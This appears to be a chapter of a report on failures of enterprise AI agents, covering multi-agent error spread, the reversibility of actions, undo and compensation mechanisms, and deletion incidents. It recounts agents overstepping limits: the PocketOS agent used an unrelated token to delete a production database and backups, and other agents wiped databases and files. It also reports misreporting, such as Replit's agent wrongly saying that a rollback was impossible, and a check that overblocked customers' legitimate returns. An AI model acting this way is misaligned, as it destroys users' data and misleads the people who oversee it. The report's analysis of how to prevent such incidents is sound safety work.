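Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a hierarchy, a debate and a vote, with three Qwen models answering questions that required several documents. REPA's ranking of how sensitive the arrangements were under different conditions had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the steps in between. REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. REPA could therefore help a company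 decide which workflow to check first, but not estimate how much damage to expect.

The method also helped with repairs. The researchers disabled one agent's function, which cut accuracy to about 17%, and then limited themselves to restoring a single agent's instructions. When REPA chose which agent to restore, accuracy recovered to about 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

In the same experiments, an error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in a source that all the agents used lowered it by 16 to 27. The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy on clean input but still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared source was wrong. At the furniture maker, if one agent makes a wrong match, the others can still object. But if the supplier list contains the wrong bank details, all the agents, including one that the company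 added as a check, may agree on the wrong payment.

### From simulated workflows to real ones

These failure rates, like those from the tests of single agents, do not apply directly to companies. Ma and colleagues designed each workflow so that a particular failure could occur, and they put some of the agents under pressure to perform. The chains and question-answering groups produced only text, so there was no bank or supplier that could reject a payment or complain.

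Errors are also less able to spread at most companies. In consultations up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues rarely found companies that deliberately connected several agents, except for coding tools that assign parts of a task to helper agents. When a customer-service system did use several agents, one typically handed the case to another with all the original context, and often only one was active at a time. This kind of handoff avoids much of the information loss in the discount workflow.

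Other features of real workplaces could make matters worse. Agents that serve different employees may interact through shared documents and calendars, even though nobody planned or tested them as a joint system. They may also run for months, whereas the simulated workflows were short. Companies have little reason to publish the failures they catch internally, so public records are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

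In experiments by Ma and colleagues, four of the five failures studied occurred with all ten models, and the fifth occurred with six. No model was the safest on all five, and a model's rank on one failure only weakly predicted its rank on another. A company is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by buying a better model, and needs to test its own handovers.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

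The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. These systems have two properties. Their parts interact in complex ways, so small failures combine in sequences that nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack or time to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

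Perrow's leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread the state of the reactor and reduced its emergency cooling. Perrow concluded that extra safety devices can add to the danger, because they create new interactions and encourage people to run the system harder. He also argued that an organisation can hardly have both the on-the-spot improvisation that complexity requires and the strict central rules that tight coupling requires.

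Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disputed this pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations that had remarkably few accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations train constantly, treat small errors as warnings and maintain overlapping checks. In an emergency, whoever knows most makes the decisions, whatever their rank. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

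The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He had expected the high-reliability theory to fit better, but found more support for Perrow's.

Connected agents can have both of Perrow's properties. In a compensation workflow by Ma and colleagues, five service agents could each pay a customer up to a limit, and a company-wide rule capped the customer's total. The payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although each one could be within the paying agent's limit. This is a complex interaction, since checking any single payment would not reveal the problem. The agents also act within seconds, which makes the coupling tight unless the company builds in a pause.

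In the fifth workflow, agents had to find the cause of an incident while someone wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The agents accepted this explanation in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer of the records that would have revealed the true cause when the explanation came from the vice-president.

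The repairs give some support to both theories. After Ma and colleagues changed the controls in all five workflows, the original failures recurred in only 3 of 100 new runs. An audit of those runs turned up 30 other findings, most of them further failures, though the repairs did not necessarily cause them. Perrow's theory suggests that a company should loosen the coupling where it can. A one-day delay before large payments would give the furniture maker time to notice a mix-up that none of its checks were designed to catch.

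### When the chain leaves the company

So far, one company has controlled every agent and could stop them all. Suppose Harlow Packing also uses agents. One records the unexpected £38,400 as an advance payment, and another uses the money to repay a loan. The furniture maker can switch off its own agents but not Harlow Packing's, and it may not know they exist.

Once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, or sent it data, its own company cannot reverse the action alone. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. The company needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court, all of which move far more slowly than the agents. A company can enter this situation without deciding to, because a customer or supplier may start using an agent without telling it.

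Company boundaries also make errors harder to notice. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order form with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent uses it to order 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Both agents fill in and process the form correctly, so neither produces an error message. If the two companies later investigate, each has only its own part of the log and cannot see how the other's agent reached its result.

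Many agents may also respond to the same signal at once. Reid and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped briefly wipe roughly $1 trillion off American share prices. Those trading programs were not language models, but shopping or pricing agents could cause a similar loop if they all switched to the cheapest seller at once.

Companies can agree on controls that none of them could impose alone. They can define what a quantity or a deadline means, test their agents together, and sign their logs so that investigators can combine them. A contract can include a cancellation period, and a shared platform can delay transactions or halt them when many agents act in unison. Aviation shows that such cooperation can work, since a flight from Sydney to Singapore passes between two national authorities under common rules.

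When an agent deals with another organisation, it often still deals with a person there. Pactum, a software company, supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers still negotiate through people, who may query a strange order before they fill it. If the suppliers adopt agents too, that check will disappear unless the contract requires a pause in its place.

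## What makes an action irreversible

Whether an action is irreversible depends not only on the type of action but also on who tries to undo it, what authority they have, how soon they start and what the repair costs. For example, if the furniture maker's agent pays £38,400 to Harlow Packing by mistake, Harlow Packing could return the money the same afternoon. If Harlow Packing goes bankrupt before returning it, the money is lost, even though the payment itself is the same.

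### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns the affected state to what it was before the action. If the action changed state s to s′, restoration needs a further action r such that r(s′) = s. For example, a clerk restores a supplier's record by changing the phone number back to the old one.

Compensation offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop may offer a full refund or store credit. But because of the sale, the shop may already have ordered new stock and added the customer to a mailing list, and it must decide separately what to do about each.

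An action is irreversible if the people affected can get neither restoration nor acceptable compensation, with the means and time they have. Each part of this definition can change the answer:

- Who acts: an office worker may have no way to recover a deleted folder that an administrator can recover in minutes.
- Authority: a clerk may find a supplier's old bank details in a log but lack permission to put them back.
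- Time: the delay before someone notices the mistake, plus the time the repair takes, must fit within the period in which repair is possible. If a bank can recall a payment within 24 hours and the request takes two, somebody has to notice within 22. A supplier's reminder two weeks later is no help.
- Cost: *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. A £20,000 data recovery may be routine for a bank and out of reach for a small shop.

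*Revisable by Design* also distinguishes an agent's history from the changes it has made in the world. A company can reset the agent's history to an earlier point, but this does not reverse a payment the agent has already made. An agent whose history no longer includes the payment may well pay again.

The same theory treats a task's reversibility as a property of its tools, which a company can know before the task starts. This is useful for planning but can only be an estimate, because reversibility also depends on circumstances that a list of tools doesn't show, such as Harlow Packing's approaching bankruptcy.

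An irreversible action can be harmless, such as sending a thank-you note to a supplier. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that an action a company can compensate for may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. The claim about enterprise agents therefore requires irreversible harm, which is a stronger condition than an irreversible action.

### Four kinds of irreversibility

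People may be unable to undo an action for different reasons:

- Physical irreversibility means that matter has changed for good, as when a workshop cuts oak to the wrong length.
- Informational irreversibility means either that the last copy of some information has gone or that the information has reached someone who should not have it. A backup helps only with the first.
- Legal irreversibility means that an act has changed somebody's rights or duties, as when a company signs a contract or misses the deadline for an appeal. Deleting the signed file does not end the contract.
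- Economic irreversibility means that a repair is possible in principle but costs more than the people affected can pay, or that the money to pay for it no longer exists.

One mistake can involve several of these. Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders 300 oak table tops instead of 30. An administrator can correct the order record in seconds, but the contract still binds the company, the sawmill may already have cut the wood, and reselling it may recover only part of the price.

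An undo button can obscure these differences. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. Before a rollback, TaskVM shows the user which steps it would reverse and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for. It classifies completed financial settlements and deleted account archives as irreversible. A payee might still return a settled payment voluntarily, so "irreversible" here means only that the software cannot reverse the effect.

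Harm can also become irreversible through a series of actions that are each reversible. Suppose an agent overcharges 3,000 customers by £2 each month. The company could easily refund any one of these charges, but after two years there are 72,000 of them, worth £144,000. Some customers have moved or closed their accounts, and tracing them may cost more than the company owes them. A reviewer who checked only whether each charge could be undone when it was made would have correctly approved them all.

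Backups can expire in a similar way. If a company keeps daily copies of its ledger for 30 days, a wrong entry that nobody notices for 31 days is in every copy. Classifying single actions would not catch either problem. The company would need limits on running totals and regular checks less than 30 days apart.

### Five classes of agent action

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi proposed five Reversibility Classes for tool calls. Each class describes what would happen if the call succeeded as requested, and each has a suggested rule for the agent.

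| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The actor can restore the exact prior state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
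| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act alone |

Class R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. The actor must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent overwrites a supplier's bank details. The first condition holds if a log contains the old details. The second holds if the agent has permission to edit the supplier list. But if the bank has already paid an invoice using the new details, the third condition fails, and correcting the list will not recover the money.

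The classes differ from the definition of irreversibility used here in two ways. First, they are based on what the actor can undo, so an action that an administrator could easily repair may count as R3 even though the company has lost nothing permanently. Second, R2 depends on whether the actor's side accepts the remaining difference, and a shop may consider store credit a fair settlement when the customer does not.

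Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They placed 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, the highest class. The researchers produced these draft labels with AI assistance, and the counts show how many tools are available, not how often agents use them.

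One reviewer, Sufi himself, then rated 148 of the tools. His ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases (50.7%), and were higher in 67 and lower in six. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the match rate does not measure accuracy or show independent agreement. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed, and some of the proposals contained mistakes.

The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the agreement rate to about 74%. The ratings mostly agreed at the extremes, matching for 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools. For R1, the label that allows an agent to change something without asking first, only one of 31 matched. The reviewer doubted almost every claim that an agent could restore the prior state exactly.

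The same action can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox that they tested, but not in Safari, and a draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. Labelling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would therefore be wrong in some settings.

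### Checking for a way back before acting

A company could also look for a way to undo each action just before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to do this. For each tool that changes something, a person records which other tool could reverse the change and how completely. When an agent proposes an action, the software works backwards from the last step and tries to assemble a list of steps that would undo everything.

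Each undo step u gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the person's confidence in that entry. An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents a cost such as a cancellation fee. Using up something irreplaceable scores 0, as does any effect on the outside world, such as sending an email. The whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step:

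φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π.

If the software finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the action.

Suppose an airline's agent is about to change the number of bags on one booking and cancel another. To undo this, it would rebook the cancelled flight and then reset the bags. Resetting the bags scores 0.99. The new booking would have a different reservation number and might cost more, so rebooking only compensates for the cancellation. With an assumed confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, rebooking scores 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. The sequence also scores 0.855, and the agent may proceed. If the person had set the loss at 0.30, the score would be 0.665 and the software would block both changes. If the sequence also included emailing the customer a travel certificate, its score would drop to 0.

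Taking the minimum score prevents reversible steps from offsetting an irreversible one. Ten perfectly reversible steps and one email would average 0.91, well above the threshold, but their minimum is 0. However, the minimum does not reflect accumulated losses. Twenty cancellations that score 0.855 each also score 0.855 together, although the airline might have to pay twenty fees to undo them. POLAR adds up such losses only to choose between inverse sequences that have already passed.

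Kang and colleagues tested POLAR, a check on agents' actions, with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Adding the check raised the average task reward, a measure of how well the agents did their jobs, in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the two strongest models often did worse. Qwen3.5-27B scored lower in all three domains, falling from 0.660 to 0.541 on the airline tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop. There, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may have been entitled to request.

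Blocking a weak agent's changes may have been enough to produce the gains, without the search for an inverse. In one variant, Kang and colleagues let the software use only exact inverses. The airline had none, so the software blocked almost every change, yet the reward rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. The researchers note that task reward does not measure prevented harm, and they never ran the inverse sequences to see whether they worked.

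### Saved copies and delayed deletion

Most ways of undoing a mistake have to be set up in advance. Vanlightly's blog post *Remediation*, about what should happen after an agent goes wrong, recommends methods that databases have long used. A journal records each operation before it happens. Versioned data keeps the old value when someone writes a new one, and an append-only log lets people add corrections but never overwrite earlier entries. Read-only backups are a last resort, but they help only if the agent cannot delete them. The PocketOS agent was able to delete its volume-level backups.

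With delayed deletion, when an agent deletes a file, the system moves it to a holding area and destroys it only after a set period, such as 30 days. This gives people time to notice an error before the deletion becomes permanent. But it also takes up storage and keeps data that the company may have had good reason to destroy.

Vanlightly argues that the agent that made a mistake may be the wrong one to repair it, because the misunderstanding that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. An agent can also be wrong about whether repair is possible. After Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database, it told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data.

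### Sagas, or a compensation for every step

Saved copies are of little use when a job involves several organisations, since no company can restore another's database. A method from 1987 addresses this. At the time, databases usually locked the records that a job was using until the whole job was finished, so long jobs kept everyone else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn and giving each step Ti a compensating step Ci. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps succeed, or the system stops after some step j and compensates in reverse order:

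T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

Each step releases its records as soon as it finishes, so other people can see and use the results of a job that the system may later cancel.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of agents. In its main example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and the flight home. If the second hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the first hotel and the flight, in that order, and the traveller may have to pay cancellation fees. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which others, so it can replan only the part of the trip that a problem affects. It stores booking references and cancellation deadlines outside the model because an agent may lose track of them during a long job. The experiments covered planning problems, such as rearranging a Thanksgiving dinner after a delayed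 flight, so they do not show how reliably agents would reverse real bookings.

A compensating step can fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem considered a case where a programming error in the compensating step leaves the system unable to finish the job or cancel it. They suggested keeping a second version of the step or calling in a person, which they admitted was inelegant but practical. A software reference page, arc42's *saga pattern*, lists other failures, such as a slow payment going through after the system has stopped waiting for it and issued a refund. A designer may also place an irreversible step, such as a payout or an email, too early in the sequence.

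The order of steps is one of the easiest things for a company to change. If the furniture maker's agent matched the invoice, confirmed the payee with the supplier and only then paid, every step before the payment would be easy to cancel. At present, the agent pays before anyone outside the company has a chance to object.

### Undoing failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds undo into a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. Before a repair, the system records the current state. One agent then carries out up to 20 commands, and the system calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. If the score is no higher than before, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses the recorded actions, starting with the last.

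In one STRATUS example, the severity starts at 15, rises to 22 during an upgrade and ends at 11, so the system keeps the change. In another, a faulty repair raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. Undoing a change works only for actions that have an undo. STRATUS rejects other actions or replaces them with recoverable ones. For instance, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead.

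Undo also helped the agents solve more problems. STRATUS solved nine of 13 test problems (69.2%). When the agents could try again but not undo their failed attempts, they solved three (23.1%), and with only one attempt they solved two (15.4%). Failed repairs had apparently left the system harder to fix. With so few problems, the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

The guarantee in STRATUS depends on two strong assumptions, that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, especially when a system interacts with the outside world. For example, if a customer's order failed while the severity was at 30, returning the severity to 15 does not reverse that failure for the customer.

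### Not knowing whether the action happened

Before an agent can undo or repeat an action, it needs to know whether the action took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the agent doesn't know. For example, an agent renews a subscription for 1,200, the payment service charges the customer, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only an error message, and if it tries again, the customer pays twice.

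The main experiment used two small Llama models on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. Each trial had two runs, one normal and one in which the confirmation was lost. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In trials where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost confirmation 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials. Commercial models showed a similar gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

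A known remedy is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the agent attaches to a request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. In the three tasks where the receiving system supported such keys, agents using them always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Six other systems had no protection against duplicates, and the keys made no difference in those. Sah and colleagues therefore found no statistically reliable benefit across all 12 tasks. Whether an agent can safely repeat an action depends heavily on the receiving system, which the company may not control. Refunds carry the same risk, since an agent that loses the confirmation of a refund may issue a second one.

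### When an undo erases later work

Colleagues and customers keep working before anyone finds an error, so by the time someone reverses it, they may have changed the same file or database. A simple undo can then destroy their work.

Waghmare and Sufi tested two ways to undo an agent's edit in four small text files after a person had edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both edits in all four files. The second method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both edits were on the same line, this method stopped and left the decision to a person.

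The result was more misleading in SQLite, a common database program. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with that person's row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test comparing the two states would have missed the loss and reported a perfect recovery.

In Git, a system that programmers use to track changes to code, the standard undo command reverses the most recent change. In tests where a colleague made a change after the agent's mistake, the command removed the colleague's change from the latest version of the history and left the mistake in place. The colleague's file survived on disk. Checking for later changes before undoing protected the colleague's work, but the mistake still remained until someone dealt with it by hand. The tests were small and deliberately chosen, and the edits came one after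 another. Simultaneous edits would probably be harder to handle.

The right target is therefore often the state that would exist if the mistake had never happened and everyone else had done their work, rather than the earlier state. Suppose the furniture maker has 100 chairs in stock, and its agent wrongly records that 30 have been sold, which lowers the recorded stock to 70. A colleague then sells 10, which lowers it to 60. Adding 30 back gives the correct figure of 90, whereas restoring the old figure of 100 would ignore the real sale. Garcia-Molina and Salem made the same point about airline seats. A cancellation should subtract one from the number of reservations, because restoring the old number would erase bookings that other passengers had made since.

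Even this fails if someone has acted on the wrong figure. Suppose a manager saw that only 60 chairs were left and ordered 50 more. Even after the figure is corrected, the company will end up with 140 chairs instead of the 90 it would have had without the mistake. Korth and colleagues call such later actions dependent transactions. Their method leaves these in place and aims only for a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the mistake. The alternative is to reverse every dependent action and everything that depends on it in turn, but the number of reversals can grow uncontrollably. Dependent actions accumulate while an error goes unnoticed, so the error can become harder to undo every day even if the company keeps a perfect backup.

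### A deleted message, a restored file and a refunded payment

Suppose the furniture maker's agent announces on the company's public page that a range of chairs has been discontinued, and an employee deletes the message ten minutes later, returning the page to its earlier state. If nobody opened the page in that time, according to the server's records, this is a full restoration. If a retailer read the message and ordered from a competitor, deleting it did not undo its effect. A quick correction might still persuade the retailer to come back, in which case the company has compensated for the mistake.

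Waghmare and Sufi would put the message in R4, even though the employee could delete it, because it was intended for outsiders. This is stricter than the definition used here, but sensible for a rule that must be applied before the agent posts a message, when nobody can know who will read it or whether a correction will satisfy them.

An error in a file is easiest to reverse when the file was private, a complete copy existed and nobody had used the wrong version. If the file was a price list and a salesperson had already sent the wrong version to a customer, restoring it corrects the next quotation but not the one the customer has received. The company may have to honour the wrong price, or apologise and risk losing the sale.

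A refund returns a customer's balance to its earlier figure, but it is compensation rather than restoration because the customer has been without the money in the meantime. A customer with savings may find it entirely acceptable to get £1,200 back after three days. If the missing money caused a customer's rent payment to fail, the company would also have to cover the bank charges, and no refund would be enough if the customer had already lost the flat.

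## Lost data and lost money

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the software's live database. The loss looked permanent until PocketOS's cloud provider recovered the data three days later.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, while his customers were still missing records. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the deletion happened in five steps:

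1. During a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software, the agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
3. It looked for an access token, a digital key for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
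4. The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions.
5. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the request without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds it removed the production database and the backups on the same volume.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, while its API carried them out immediately and irreversibly. An employee who deleted the volume through the dashboard would therefore have had two days to reverse the mistake. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

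The newest backup that Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his 27 April message announcing that Railway had recovered it.

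Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, both date the deletion to 24 April. Crane's post supports that date. Cape Argus (2026) dates the post to 25 April, and Crane wrote in it that the deletion happened the previous afternoon. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives Friday, 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday.

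### The founder, the provider and the agent

Crane is the best source for the effects on customers, but he wrote before the recovery and was angry with both Cursor and Railway. Railway's account is biased the other way, since the same post advertises the company's safety features. Both accounts are most convincing where they concede something against their own interest. Railway admits that its API offered no undo and that its token screen did not make the right level of access obvious. Crane's three-month-old backup implies that PocketOS kept no recent full copy of its own elsewhere.

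Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, so each gave complete control over an account, but according to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed and PocketOS's happened to have the widest access. Both may be right about the backups. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, as Crane complains, but it also kept separate off-site copies for disasters. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

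When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had broken its safety rules. Many reports called this a confession. It is weak evidence, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event from the text in front of it, which here included a question from an unhappy user. Live Science notes that agents can also produce text that appeases the user.

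An investigator can confirm from a log that the agent used the token and sent the request, and Crane could compare the rules the agent quoted with the rules it had been given. No similar check can confirm what the agent "guessed". Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback was possible. An investigator can use an agent's explanation to decide which records to check first, but shouldn't treat it as a finding about the cause.

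### What PocketOS could not get back

Railway reports that it recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware says the restoration appears complete. The deletion was therefore reversible, but PocketOS could not reverse it alone and did not know that anyone could.

The rental firms could not recover the Saturday they spent on emergency manual work, and some of their customers may have gone elsewhere. PocketOS had resumed service from the old backup, so it presumably had to merge the recovered data with whatever its customers had entered since. Money could compensate for most of this. Neither Crane nor Railway describes a firm that closed or a person whose loss money could not compensate.

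The PocketOS incident is therefore good evidence that an agent's error can get past written rules, access keys and a company's own backups, but not that the resulting harm is irreversible. The third premise failed because the provider had kept a copy that PocketOS did not know about, and a different provider might not have.

### How other deletions ended

Other companies and users have also come close to losing data permanently. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a deletion at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. A coding agent was moving the organisation's systems with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a record of what exists. The record was out of date, and the agent ran the command to destroy everything in it. This deleted the production database and its automatic backups. The organisation got the data back a day later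 from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally.

In November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). Baude recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not access.

In all these cases, the agent could not reach the surviving copy. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, that copy was also not part of the customer's own recovery plan. A company that relies on such a copy should find out whether its provider promises one in the contract, how old the copy may be and how long a recovery takes.

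A web developer had a less complete recovery in July 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells what the developer wrote on Reddit, which is the only evidence for the case. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a database tool that empties and rebuilds a disposable "shadow" database, but gave the tool the live database's address. The tool wiped all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from an outdated plan. Two tables disappeared altogether because the plan did not include them.

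Backups and other sources supplied most of the missing information, but the developer had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. If the account is accurate, some of the data may be permanently lost. But the site was a hobby project, and nobody has reported serious harm from the loss.

In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 of a developer's project files in 103 seconds. This case is harder to assess because Cross presents the deletion as fact, while TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls it alleged. Cross adds that the user had told Claude Code to change only a test copy.

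### The television season that no agent may have deleted

The 2026 case that looks most expensive probably did not involve an AI agent. On 14 October, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

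TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026) objected in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this did not rule out AI involvement. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026) wrote in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involvement.

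TV4 has an interest in the matter, but its finding outweighs an anonymous allegation that nobody has supported with a log or a named witness. TV4 has confirmed that the edited season is gone, that the backup failed and that the premiere has moved to 2027. The raw footage survives, so the editors can edit the season again, though this will take considerable time. The case shows that a deletion does more harm when the backup fails, but it should not count as an agent's error.

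### When a payment becomes final

A company can restore a lost database if it has kept a copy, but it can recover a payment only by getting the money back from whoever now holds it.

After a payer gives a payment instruction, the banks exchange the details and then settle, meaning the paying bank transfers the money to the receiving bank. The payment becomes final when the payment system's rules no longer let the payer withdraw it. A recall is a request to get the money back. Before finality, a recall can cancel the payment, but afterwards it usually depends on the recipient's consent.

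The time available to cancel or reverse a payment depends on the payment system. A Bacs payment, which many British companies use for wages and suppliers, takes three working days, and the payer can usually withdraw it before the third. A Faster Payment normally arrives within seconds, and the payer cannot cancel it. The rules for ACH transfers, the standard American bank payments, allow a reversal within five banking days for a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient, but the reversal can fail if the recipient has emptied the account. Public blockchains usually have no operator who can reverse a confirmed transfer, so only the recipient can return the money.

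By using Bacs, the furniture maker could therefore gain up to two days to notice a wrong payment. Confirmation of Payee, the British service that compares the payee's name with the name on the account, would not have caught the Harlow mix-up. The agent took both the name and the account number from Harlow Packing's record, so they matched.

The recipient of a final payment is also not necessarily entitled to keep it. In many legal systems, including England's, someone who receives money by mistake must generally return it, with exceptions such as when they have spent it in good faith. But the payer may have to sue, and a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. If Harlow Packing's creditors receive 5p for each pound they are owed, the furniture maker gets back £1,920 of its £38,400.

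### Knight Capital and the cost of each minute

Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. It used ordinary automated trading software, not an AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order that also fined the firm $12 million.

Knight had installed new code for sending orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had since moved the counter that triggered the stop. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent more than four million orders to the market and traded 397 million shares.

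Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. One trading account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic block.

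Knight could not cancel the trades, because other investors had bought and sold in good faith. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. Knight survived on $400 million of emergency investment and merged with a rival the following year.

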